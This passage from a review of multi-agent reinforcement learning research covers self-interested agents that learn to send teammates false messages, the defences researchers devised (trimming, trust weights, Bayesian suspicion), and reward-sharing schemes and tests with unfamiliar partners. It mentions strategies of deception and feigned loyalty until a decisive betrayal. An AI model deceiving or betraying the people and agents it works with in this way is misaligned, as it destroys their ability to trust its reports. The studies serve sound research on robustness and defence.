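The drop from 67.1 to 58.6 with a silent outsider is harder to interpret because it may mean only that more agents were sharing the cells. The first map has about 346 free cells, each worth one point, so six agents cannot average more than about 58. An average of 67.1 fits five agents sharing about 336 points. Six loyal agents sharing the same points would average 56, which is less than the loyal members earned alongside the silent outsider. The split-coverage average of 52.9 is also too high for six agents, who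 would have earned 317 points from a half-map of only 288 cells. The comparison between a silent and a communicating outsider avoids this problem because both cases have the same number of agents.

That comparison also shows that false messages did different kinds of harm in different tasks. In the first coverage task, the six agents together earned about 339 points with a silent outsider and 332 with a communicating one. The outsider took points from the team, but the group still covered nearly as much of the map by the end of the episode. In path planning, the total fell from about 438 to 171, as the outsider gained 20 points and the other fifteen agents together lost 287.

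### False messages and contested resources

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct loyal agents' observations from their messages. The loyal agents' decoded messages matched what they had observed. The outsider's messages, decoded in the same way, contained false information about the cells it had covered or, in path planning, the location of its goal.

The researchers also decoded the combined information that each teammate used to choose its actions. When the outsider could communicate, this information became inaccurate about which cells the group had covered. This suggests that the wrong reconstruction was not simply due to the outsider using a different code.

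The outsider's reward did not encourage it to lie or to harm the team. In a control experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok put the outsider alone in one half of a divided map and the team in the other, but still let them exchange messages. Communication then made no difference to either side's return. When the outsider shared the team's half, communication affected returns again. The harmful messages therefore depended on competition for the same cells, as well as on self-interest. The control did not test whether a self-interested agent would learn to send useful messages if it gained by helping the team.

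### Why the order of training matters

In the cheap-talk model, the receiver knows the sender's interests and discounts its messages. The team in the second stage of training cannot do this, because it learned to use messages when every sender was loyal and its policies then stayed fixed. The outsider trained for millions of steps to exploit those policies, so the return of 45.6 measures the harm to a team that cannot adapt.

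Once the team could learn again, its average rose to 60.8 and the outsider's return fell to 32.9, below the 45.5 it had earned when silent. The outsider also earned less than a silent one in the other two tasks. Some of this change may have come from extra training making the team better at the task itself. But the result suggests that the false messages worked only until the team learned not to rely on them.

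The team was also the last to be trained. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides simultaneously to future work, so their results do not show whether the outsider could have found new ways to mislead the retrained team. A team whose policies never change after deployment is closer to the second stage than to the third, in which the team was retrained.

### Learners that average their estimates

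A self-interested member can also mislead others while they are still learning. In consensus learning, each agent sees only its own reward but learns to maximise the group's average. It estimates that average from its own experience, exchanges estimates with its neighbours and moves its own estimate towards their mean. This lets the agents pursue a common objective without revealing their individual rewards.

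Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, prove that one member can get the others to maximise its objective by continually sending its own estimates and ignoring everyone else's. This works because the other, loyal agents average their estimates with the ones they receive. Suppose two loyal agents start with an estimate of 0 and a third agent always reports 10. If the loyal agents repeatedly take the mean of all three numbers, their estimates rise to 3.3, 5.6, 7.0 and so on towards 10. Loyal agents also learn from their own rewards, but these adjustments become smaller over time and cannot offset the influence of an agent that never adjusts to the others.

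In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021), each agent discards extreme values before averaging. An agent that expects at most H disloyal neighbours drops up to H values above its own and up to H below. With H = 1, the two loyal agents in the example would discard the 10 and stay at 0.

The experiments tested the trimming defence on a small grid where five agents had to reach separate destinations without colliding. When every agent was loyal, trimming barely changed returns. Without trimming, a single greedy agent led the others to maximise its reward instead of the group's. With trimming, the loyal agents learned good policies despite the greedy agent, and also despite a faulty agent and one that deliberately tried to lower their returns.

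The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. It requires a well-connected network and ensures only that the loyal members end up near a local optimum. Trimming can remove unusual values from loyal members, so the possible error grows with the differences between their rewards. If the loyal members all receive the same reward, as in a strict team, this error disappears and a disloyal member cannot distort their estimates in the long run, though it can still harm them through its actions.

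### Deciding whom to believe

Teams can also filter messages after training. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) gives each message a confidence weight, so suspicious messages have less influence. The table shows loyal members' average returns in one set of the paper's results, for groups of six agents.

| Group | No filtering | Confidence weights | Plain median |
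|---|---|---|---|
| All loyal | 11.8 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| One naive disloyal member | 5.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| One omniscient disloyal member | 7.4 | 8.3 | Not reported |

The weights barely reduced a loyal team's performance and removed most of the harm from a naive disloyal member, but they helped much less against an omniscient one. Taking the median of the messages was a poor alternative. Loyal agents averaged 7.6 without communicating, so the median lost most of the benefit of communication even when no agent lied.

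*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) presents a method that lets agents compare what others report with what they do, without retraining. Each agent starts with 100 per cent trust in the others. It then works out what it would have done in the situation another agent reported. If the other agent's action would have been nearly as good in that situation, it trusts that agent more, and otherwise less.

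In a version of Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task with three loyal agents and one self-interested agent, this method covered about as much of the map as an ideal version of an earlier message filter. The earlier filter stopped working after the loyal agents retrained and changed their messages.

Checking actions against reports requires agents to send observations that others can interpret, and to have either identical policies or access to one another's. Piazza and Behzadan also assume that a third party can verify each agent's position. Loyal members could lose trust if they make mistakes or find an unusual but good move. An outsider could also keep its teammates' trust by choosing lies that fit its actions.

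### Training with members who may be disloyal

Filtering messages is not enough if a disloyal member can also do harm through its actions. A team can prepare by training with disloyal members, but it must then decide how suspicious to be. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, argue that methods that treat every teammate as a possible enemy are too cautious, because an attacker is unlikely to control them all. In computer science, a "Byzantine" member is one that may behave in any way.

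In the landmark game, even a little suspicion can lose a team points. Suppose two agents have agreed to meet at left green, but one believes its partner is loyal with probability p. A disloyal partner would go to right green to hurt the team. Left green is then worth 2p − 20(1 − p) on average and gray is worth 0.4p, so left green is better only if p exceeds about 93 per cent. At 90 per cent, the agent should choose gray. If its partner is loyal, the pair then misses out on the 2 points.

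In the method of Li, Guo and colleagues, agents use what they observe to update their beliefs about who is loyal. Suppose that in an earlier step of the game, loyal partners take the expected action 95 per cent of the time and disloyal ones only half the time. Seeing the expected action once raises p from 90 to about 94 per cent, and left green becomes the better choice. The researchers prove that, given enough time, these agents do at least as well against a worst-case attacker as agents that rely only on their initial beliefs. They also report that the method did better than earlier ones in a matrix game, a foraging game and StarCraft II, with at most one disloyal agent per episode.

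In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), language models cooperated much less by the second round if one member had broken its promise. Open betrayal like this is easy to learn from, but a member that behaves loyally until a decisive moment gives the others no such warning.

These methods prepare a team for an attacker that tries to make it fail, whereas a self-interested member only maximizes its own reward. A team trained for the worst case may therefore trust such a member too little, even though their interests partly overlap.

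### Results from 2025 and 2026

Preparing a team for one kind of disturbance does not reliably protect it from another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. They disturbed the observations or actions of one agent or all agents, and also varied the environment. Policies that worked despite noise in every agent's actions could still fail when one agent's observations were wrong. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations.

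Li, Mao and colleagues changed only training settings, such as the critic's learning rate, and improved both cooperation without disturbances, by 53 per cent on average, and performance under disturbances, by 35 per cent. Sharing one policy network among all agents, a common practice, could make teams less robust. The tests with a single disturbed agent were fairly mild, however. When the researchers disturbed its actions, it followed the disruptive policy only 20 per cent of the time, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's outsider pursued its own reward throughout.

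Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, show that some risks are impossible to learn from experience. In their model, a central planner assigns an action to each member, but an unknown group of disloyal members can secretly replace the actions assigned to them. The planner sees only its plan, the reward and the next state. The goal is to find a plan that earns as much as possible even if the disloyal members choose the most damaging actions.

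For example, a planner may have to choose between two plans. Plan 1 earns a point unless member A betrays the team, and plan 2 earns a point unless member B does. One of these members is disloyal but has behaved loyally so far, so both plans have always earned a point. Plan 2 is safe if A is disloyal and plan 1 is safe if B is, but the planner's records are the same in both cases. However it chooses, it will therefore pick the unsafe plan at least half the time in one of the two cases.

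Sun and Wang therefore divide the planner's shortfall relative to the best secure plan into two parts. The first is its shortfall against the behaviour that the disloyal members have shown. Their learning method keeps the total of this part over K episodes below a bound that grows roughly with √K, so the bound on the average per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The second is the harm that the disloyal members could have done but did not, which no learning method can eliminate using only what the planner observes. If the disloyal members always do their worst, the second part is zero, and the planner can learn a secure policy without ever identifying them.

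The best defence also depends on what the disloyal members know. If they see the team's plan before acting, the team loses nothing by using a fixed plan for each situation. If they act without seeing it, the team may need to randomise, as it does in the matching game.

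## Experiments that vary how much team members care about their own reward

Blumenkamp and Prorok's outsider cared only about its own reward, while its teammates cared only about the team's. Many groups fall between these extremes, and researchers study them by rewarding each member partly for its own results and partly for the group's, then varying the proportions. In some of these experiments, groups whose members kept part of their reward for themselves earned more in total than groups that shared everything.

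Changing how much team members care about their own reward can change which behaviour is in their interest, so that a better outcome becomes an equilibrium. It can also make a good plan easier to learn without changing whether following it is in their interest. Total reward rises in both cases, so a higher total is not enough to distinguish them.

### Why a shared reward can be hard to learn from

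Suppose each agent in a group has a 10 per cent chance of picking an apple at each step, and each apple is worth one point. If two agents split all their apples equally, an agent's own apple adds half a point to its reward, and its partner's apples add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect of its own apple is 3.3 times this variation. In a group of six, the ratio is only 1.5, so an agent needs more experience to learn that picking apples increases its reward.

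Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, write that as the group keeps growing, some agent earns a reward at almost every step and each agent's share becomes nearly constant. An agent therefore cannot tell which of its own actions helped.

A shared reward also goes to agents that do nothing while others work, so training does little to change their behavior. It can blur roles too, because an agent in an overstaffed role gets the same reward as one doing a job the group badly needs. Individual rewards avoid these problems, but they give no credit for work that benefits only others, and they can turn teammates into rivals for the same apples.

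### Credo: weights on self, team and everyone

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, give each agent a "credo", which consists of three weights that add up to 1. During training, an agent's reward is

ψ × (its own reward) + φ × (its team's average reward) + ω × (everyone's average reward).

Suppose six agents form three teams of two, and one of them picks an apple worth one point. If all the weight is on everyone's reward, each agent gets 1/6 of a point. If the weight is 0.2 on the agent's own reward and 0.8 on everyone's, the picker gets 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 points and each of the others gets 0.13. The total is still one point, but the picker gets twice as much as under equal sharing.

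The main test was Cleanup, a game with an orchard and a river. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick and nothing for removing waste from the river. Apples grow fastest when the river is clean and stop growing when waste covers 40 per cent of it. Each agent earns more by picking apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, the apples run out.

Radke and colleagues tried all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, with eight training runs for each. All six agents had the same weights. The table shows four of the combinations.

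| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

Fully self-interested agents earned the least. The five best combinations of weights each earned at least 30 per cent more than full sharing. Three of these five put a weight of 0.2 on self, while the other two put no weight on self and at least 0.8 on the team. A group could therefore do well without any individual self-interest, as long as agents shared mainly with one partner instead of all five others.

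The rewards depended on how the agents divided the work. Under full sharing, most runs ended with four cleaners and two pickers, who collected about 700 apples each in the run the paper illustrates. With a weight of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on everyone, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. With weights of 0.4 on self and 0.6 on the team, too few agents cleaned, and the four main pickers averaged just over 400. These apple counts come from single runs. Four pickers with 600 apples each would give an average reward of 400 per agent, well above 305.5, so the average run must have gone worse than the illustrated one.

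Under full sharing, every agent would have been better off with four pickers. The agents missed this plan even though their interests were identical, as the altruistic travellers on the long routes did. Extra self-interest probably helped them learn, since it could not have brought their interests any closer together. Radke and colleagues also suspect that agents in a large sharing group struggle to work out what their own actions contribute, but they did not test this directly. One test would be to give fully sharing agents a central critic that estimates each agent's contribution, and see whether the advantage of self-interest disappears.

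An earlier paper, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), supports the idea that group size matters. In Cleanup, three teams of two and two teams of three both earned more than six agents who shared all their rewards. With either team size, the six agents usually settled into two cleaners and four pickers.

### Who gets the apples

A high average reward can hide large differences between agents. Radke and colleagues measure equality as 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means everyone gets the same reward. Full sharing scores 1 by definition, and the combinations with the highest rewards also scored high.

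Part of this equality comes directly from the sharing rule, because equality is measured on rewards after sharing. If four pickers collect 600 apples each and two cleaners collect none, equality before sharing is 0.67. With a weight of 0.2 on an agent's own reward and 0.8 on the average reward of all six, pickers get 440 points each, cleaners get 320 each, and equality rises to 0.93.

When agents give a weight of 0.2 to their own reward and 0.8 to their team's, equality is only 0.80. The two cleaners belong to different teams and get 240 points each, while their teammates get 360 each. The third team has two pickers, who get 600 each. Radke and colleagues (2022) note that this team free-rides on the other two. Teams can therefore learn a more productive division of labour and still share its benefits unevenly.

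### When a weak signal helps

The credo experiments also included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams. In each round, an agent could give up 1 point so that its partner gained 5. It knew which team its partner belonged to, and partners were equally likely to come from any team.

Self-interested agents quickly stopped cooperating. Agents that shared rewards only within their team learned to cooperate with teammates. Almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, even though their team lost a point each time they did.

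Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that success with teammates encouraged cooperation in general. Splitting the loss from helping an outsider among five teammates may also have mattered. Each lost only 0.2 points, which an agent could easily miss among the results of its teammates' games. If so, the weak signal that kept agents from finding the best plan in Cleanup helped the population here by hiding the benefit of defecting.

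Agents that fully shared rewards already cooperated with everyone, which is the best possible outcome, so this game gives no evidence that self-interest improves on full sharing. Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward still cooperated when the helper lost 1 point, but cooperated less often when the helper lost 3.

### Agents that choose their own weights

Designers rarely know the best weights in advance. Radke and Tilbury therefore give each agent a second learner that can change the agent's weights by 0.2 after every 96 episodes of Cleanup. It learns from the reward the agent earned with its current weights.

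Agents whose weights could change began with full sharing and averaged 320 points by the end of training, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed at full sharing. Agents that always shared only with their teammate scored higher than both groups. In one run, the group began with three cleaners and three pickers before one cleaner became a picker. Radke and Tilbury call these results preliminary because they come from four runs of each version. They also used newer software and trained the agents for twice as long, so these scores are not comparable with the 230 and 305 points in the earlier experiment.

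Letting agents choose their weights could also bring back the original dilemma. The method divides the shared pool according to how much weight each agent puts on it. If everyone shares fully and four pickers collect 600 apples each, every agent gets 400 points, but a picker that stopped sharing would get 600. If other pickers followed, the cleaners would lose their reason to clean. Four runs that started from full sharing are not enough to rule this out.

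### Hunting for shared or individual rewards

Sharing rewards gives agents a reason to clean in Cleanup, but it can also give an agent in a hunt a reason to let another agent make the catch.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two agents, called wolves, to catch one prey in a game called Wolfpack. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are that close. A wolf outside that distance gets nothing, so the two are not strictly a team. They hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or when the reward reached further. Some pairs met before hunting. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

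Hunting alone is easier to learn because a wolf can ignore its partner. Leibo and colleagues found that wolves with larger neural networks hunted together more often, even though the rewards were the same. Some of the solitary hunting was therefore due to the difficulty of learning to coordinate.

Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, compared shared and individual rewards more directly. They removed the obstacles from the predator-prey game and used one, two or three predators, each of which learned independently. Only the predator that caught the prey earned a point under individual rewards, while every predator earned one under shared rewards.

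Predators that could accelerate at least as fast as the prey almost always caught it, even alone. A predator with 80 per cent of the prey's acceleration rarely caught it alone. When two of these slower predators had individual rewards, both chased the prey, but when they shared rewards, one chased while the other waited to block the prey's escape.

The researchers compared maps of where each agent spent its time. With individual rewards, the correlations between the prey's map and the two predators' maps were 0.83 and 0.78. With shared rewards, they were 0.65 for the chaser and 0.01 for the blocker.

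To check whether pairs gained more than the benefit of a second attempt, Tsutsui and colleagues calculated how often at least one of two independent predators would succeed. If a lone predator succeeded 20 per cent of the time, at least one of two would succeed 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of the time. Pairs with shared rewards did much better than this benchmark, but pairs with individual rewards did not.

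The shared reward probably improved incentives here, because a blocker that earns nothing when its partner makes the catch has little reason to keep blocking. But with three predators, groups succeeded about equally often under both kinds of reward. Even predators with individual rewards sometimes cut off the prey's escape, using the edges of the area and each other's movements. Self-interested predators can therefore help one another while pursuing their own rewards, if there are enough of them in a confined space.

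The prey learned alongside the predators, so groups in the simulations faced different opponents. A second experiment largely avoided this problem by having ten people control the prey with a joystick. They played 50 episodes against each of the five groups of slower predators. Larger groups again caught the prey more often and more quickly, so the predators had learned more than how to beat the prey they trained with. However, the people escaped less often than the trained prey had, so the experiment didn't test the predators against stronger opponents.

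### Individual rewards as a training aid

Individual rewards give agents clear feedback but can lead them to put themselves first. To limit this, a designer can begin with individual rewards and gradually share more. According to *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), the developers of OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the video game Dota 2, did this with a setting called "team spirit". Each agent kept 76 per cent of its own reward at first and 20 per cent, an equal share among the five, by the end.

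Individual Reward Assisted Team Policy Learning (IRAT), a method from 2022, gives each agent two policies. One learns from frequent individual rewards and the other from the rarer team reward, with limits on how far the two can differ. Agents can learn basic skills quickly through the first policy and transfer them to the second. MERL, the evolutionary method in the deception experiments, combines individual and team rewards for a similar purpose. All these methods use individual rewards to help agents learn, but the goal is still to maximise the team's reward.

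### How much do players need to share?

When players do have separate interests, a natural question is how little they can share and still cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, study a contract in which each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Player i then receives

s × (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

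The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own reward that players can keep while still preferring to cooperate whatever the others do. If each of the n players keeps a share s = 1/n, everyone receives the group's average reward and the players form a team.

In a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other.

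- Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a player 3 and defecting gives it 4s. Cooperating is better if s is below 3/4.
- Against a defector, cooperating gives a player 4(1 − s) and defecting gives it 1. Cooperating is again better if s is below 3/4.

The self-interest level is therefore 3/4. The table shows a player's reward before any sharing and when both players keep 70 per cent.

| | Other cooperates: before | Other cooperates: after | Other defects: before | Other defects: after |
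|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better in both cases, although each player still cares more about its own reward than the other's.

Markov games are usually too complicated for this calculation, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level of reward sharing by experiment. They first train agents with no sharing, which often leads to a poor outcome. They then increase sharing in steps and look for the level at which the total reward recovers. Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test harder because the agents have to unlearn it.

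The researchers tested seven agents in two games from Melting Pot, a collection of test games. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only if agents leave some in each patch. The other, Clean Up, is a version of the river game. The table shows the groups' average total rewards over five runs near the estimated level.

| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
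| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level to be 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent that keeps 29 per cent of its reward gives each of the other six about 12 per cent, so it still values its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's.

The estimates depend partly on the significance threshold. Each is the largest share whose result was not significantly worse than the best at a threshold of 0.1. In Clean Up, a share of 0.29 was excluded because its p-value was 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have matched the one for Commons Harvest.

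Sharing more of the reward changed the agents' incentives in both games, but learning problems remained. In Commons Harvest, seven agents together never earned as much as one agent alone. When they shared rewards equally, each would have earned more if six had stood in a corner and let one agent that had been trained alone do the picking.

In a further test, the agents began with skills they had learned alone, without any experience of selfish groups. In both games, total reward was highest when agents kept the estimated self-interest level, even compared with equal sharing. Equal sharing removes every conflict of interest, so the advantage over it probably came from easier learning. Agents that kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, so the amount of sharing a group needs depends on what its agents have already learned.

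### When sharing does not help

In Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot game, a learning failure can easily look like a conflict of interest. Five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives one point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives two points split equally among all five agents. A self-interested agent gets more immediate reward from eating a red mushroom (1 point instead of 0.4), but eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and the agent also benefits when others eat green ones.

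Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms was usually the better choice even for an agent that cared only about its own reward. Agents that trained in the full group from the start did not learn this, because most of the benefit came much later. They ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned little. Agents that trained in gradually larger groups learned to eat green ones without sharing rewards, and making them share slightly reduced their total reward.

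An experimenter who saw only the first group might have blamed selfishness and added reward sharing. The better remedy was a different training schedule.

### Learning to share, pay and punish

In D3C, a method from Gemp and colleagues, each agent adjusts the proportion of its reward that it passes to every other agent as it learns. At first it keeps 99 per cent. In the reinforcement learning version, each agent repeatedly makes a small random change to these proportions and keeps it for a while. If its results get worse, it moves the proportions in the opposite direction. D3C only redistributes rewards, so the group's total for any given behaviour stays the same.

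In one test, four drivers travel between two points. Without a shortcut, they split evenly between two routes and each takes 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens, each driver can save time by taking it, but once all four do, each trip takes 80 minutes. Ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes, while those using D3C stayed close to the best possible average. The ordinary learners had found the equilibrium, so D3C helped by changing the drivers' incentives.

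Cooperation under D3C was not always stable. In one game, two agents that could take each other's coins learned to cooperate, defected for a while, and then cooperated again. Gemp and colleagues saw such swings with various settings.

Gemp and colleagues also tested D3C on Cleanup with five agents. The D3C agents earned more, both individually and in total, than agents that kept their own rewards. Under full sharing, two agents always cleaned, whereas D3C agents took turns. Gemp and colleagues treat full sharing as the best possible benchmark, but the credo experiments suggest that a group using it can earn much less than it could otherwise.

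Agents can also reward each other for particular actions. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent observes what the others do and decides how much reward to give them. Gemp and colleagues point out that an agent needs access to the others' policies to learn which rewards work, and that no agent gives up any of its own reward to provide them. A group can therefore appear to solve a dilemma partly because the experimenter has added reward to the game.

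Punishment alone may achieve little. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) let agents give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Self-interested agents at first fined each other so often that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop, but they did not learn to clean the river or leave apples to regrow. Fines discourage free-riding only if agents aim them at free-riders, and nothing in the agents' rewards directly encouraged them to do so.

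### Groups with mixed preferences

In most of these experiments, every agent gives the same weight to others' rewards. McKee and colleagues instead give agents different preferences about how the group divides its rewards. Each preference is a target angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At a target of 0°, the agent would get all the reward; at 45°, it would earn as much as the others do on average; and at 90°, the others would get everything. The agent's training reward is its ordinary reward minus a penalty for missing its target.

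The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. HarvestPatch is similar to Commons Harvest. The table shows the groups' average total rewards, with standard deviations.

| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0° | 588 ± 102 | −10 ± 12 |
| All the same | 45° | 666 ± 52 | 1 ± 2 |
| All the same | 90° | 1,553 ± 248 | 564 ± 235 |
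| Mixed | 45° | 764 ± 236 | 6 ± 7 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 ± 233 | 1,939 ± 561 |

In Cleanup, the mixed population with an average target of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists did better. Agents in HarvestPatch only need to show restraint, whereas in Cleanup some have to clean while others pick.

The results do not show that diversity caused the improvement in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population may have done better only because it was less altruistic on average. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixed populations earned slightly more than uniform ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

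Among uniform altruists, too, a small part of the population collected most of the reward. This is less surprising given their preferences, because five agents cannot all leave the apples to each other if the group is to earn any reward. A preference for equality does not guarantee a good outcome either, since rewards are also equal when everyone earns almost nothing.

### Does changing the rewards solve the problem?

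Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that blending agents' rewards makes the setting more cooperative without solving the original problem. A manufacturer can program a self-driving car to care about other cars, but cannot change what the passengers want. Agents that put the group first may also lose out to others that do not. On this view, cooperation counts as a solution only if no agent could increase its original reward by acting differently.

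The objection matters little for a strict team. If one firm owns all the agents and cares only about the total reward, it can train them with whatever individual rewards produce the best result. The objection matters much more for allies with different owners, because a plan that maximises the group's average reward can collapse when each ally goes back to maximising its own, as happened in Zhang's game of chicken.

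Contracts can give self-interested agents a reason to share their rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both agree to keep only 70 per cent of their own rewards and give the rest to each other get 3 points each instead of 1, so both have a reason to sign. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a share of their profits in this way. Someone would still have to enforce the payments. D3C guarantees that sharing leaves the total reward unchanged, but not that every agent benefits from taking part.

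Ivanov and colleagues propose a mediator that does not change the agents' rewards. It acts on behalf of any agent that commits to it, and agents are free to refuse. In their prisoner's dilemma example, the mediator cooperates for both players if both commit, and defects for a player who commits alone. The table gives the row player's reward.

| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other commits |
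|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| **Commit** | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the other player commits. A player cannot exploit the mediator by refusing to commit, because the mediator then defects against that player. But if both players defect independently, neither gains by committing alone. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and agents may learn it instead of the better equilibrium that the mediator makes possible.

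In longer games, the mediator has to learn what to do for every possible group of committed agents. Ivanov and colleagues found that agents may refuse to commit if the mediator only maximises the group's total reward, because some do better on their own and others prefer to exploit those who have committed. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add constraints that make the mediator account for each agent's incentive to commit.

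The experiments also vary how long a commitment lasts. Longer commitments give the mediator more power to raise the total reward, but agents must wait longer before they can withdraw. The method considers only whether a single agent would gain by refusing, so it does not prevent several agents from leaving together.

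## Tests with unfamiliar partners, some of them self-interested

The agents in the reward-sharing experiments nearly always played with partners they had trained with, so their scores reflect familiarity with each other's habits as well as skill at the game. In the landmark game, scores can fall sharply when partners are unfamiliar. A pair that has learned to meet at left green earns 2 points every time, as does a pair that has learned to meet at right green. If half of all training runs settle on each, agents paired at random from different runs choose different greens half the time and average (2 − 20)/2 = −9 points. Agents that got stuck at gray score lower in training but would do better with strangers, because they would still earn 0.4 with each other, whichever runs they came from.

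In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers who test agents only with familiar partners may mistake overfitting to those partners for progress.

### How Melting Pot tests agents

Melting Pot, the collection of games that includes Commons Harvest and Clean Up, tests agents with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which has 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Researchers can train their agents in a game however they like, except with the bots used as partners in the tests. The designers trained these bots in advance to behave in particular ways. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans the river only when other players are cleaning.

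In "resident" scenarios, the agents under test outnumber the strangers. In "visitor" scenarios, the strangers are the majority, and the agents under test may have to work out and follow the strangers' conventions. A third kind of test fills every position with copies of one agent to show what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

The score is the average return of the agents under test and excludes the returns of their unfamiliar partners. It therefore measures the tested agents as if they were a team, even if each learned to maximise only its own reward.

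A fixed division of labour is also a disadvantage in these tests, because each tested player is an independent random draw from the trained agents. Suppose seven agents have learned to play Clean Up with two cleaners and five pickers. If a scenario has six players drawn from these agents and one stranger, the probability that none of the six is a cleaner is (5/7)⁶, or about 13 per cent. A group does better if its members can change roles in response to what the others are doing.

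### High training scores, low test scores

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, each in a self-interested version and a "prosocial" version whose agents shared all their rewards. The prosocial agents formed a team during training. In the tests, the prosocial versions did worse on average than the self-interested versions.

In versions of the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two games that reward coordination, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents scored about as well in training as self-interested ones. With unfamiliar partners, the prosocial agents' scores were closer to those of an agent acting at random. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

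Clean Up was an exception, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better in it than random play. Sharing rewards can therefore be necessary for learning a useful behaviour and still leave agents open to exploitation.

In visitor scenarios, the strangers' average return was generally higher with prosocial visitors than with self-interested ones. Exceptions included the cooking games, where prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners.

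Melting Pot also includes Capture the Flag, in which everyone on the winning side gets the same reward. Some scenarios pair agents with familiar teammates against unfamiliar opponents, while others give them unfamiliar teammates too. The trained agents scored far below "exploiters", which are self-interested agents trained directly on a test scenario. However, exploiters sometimes did worse than other agents in Clean Up and open Commons Harvest, because they put their own rewards first in games that required cooperation.

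### A contest won by hand-written rules

In 2023, a public contest used four Melting Pot games: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a berry-growing game and a contest over territory. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams of researchers reached the final evaluation. Their programs faced 51 new scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline, and the top entry was a set of hand-written rules.

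The winning program gave its players ways to recognise each other. In the territory game, they began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that did not perform it as a stranger. They attacked strangers when it was safe. In Clean Up, they lined up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water became cleaners. The cleaners switched to picking apples if they saw enough other players in the river.

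The opening sequence works like the shared signals in the matching game. A learning-based entry tried something similar in the berry game by having its players take an unpopular colour. Its designers discovered on the last day that they had mixed up the codes for red and blue, and the entry did badly in that game.

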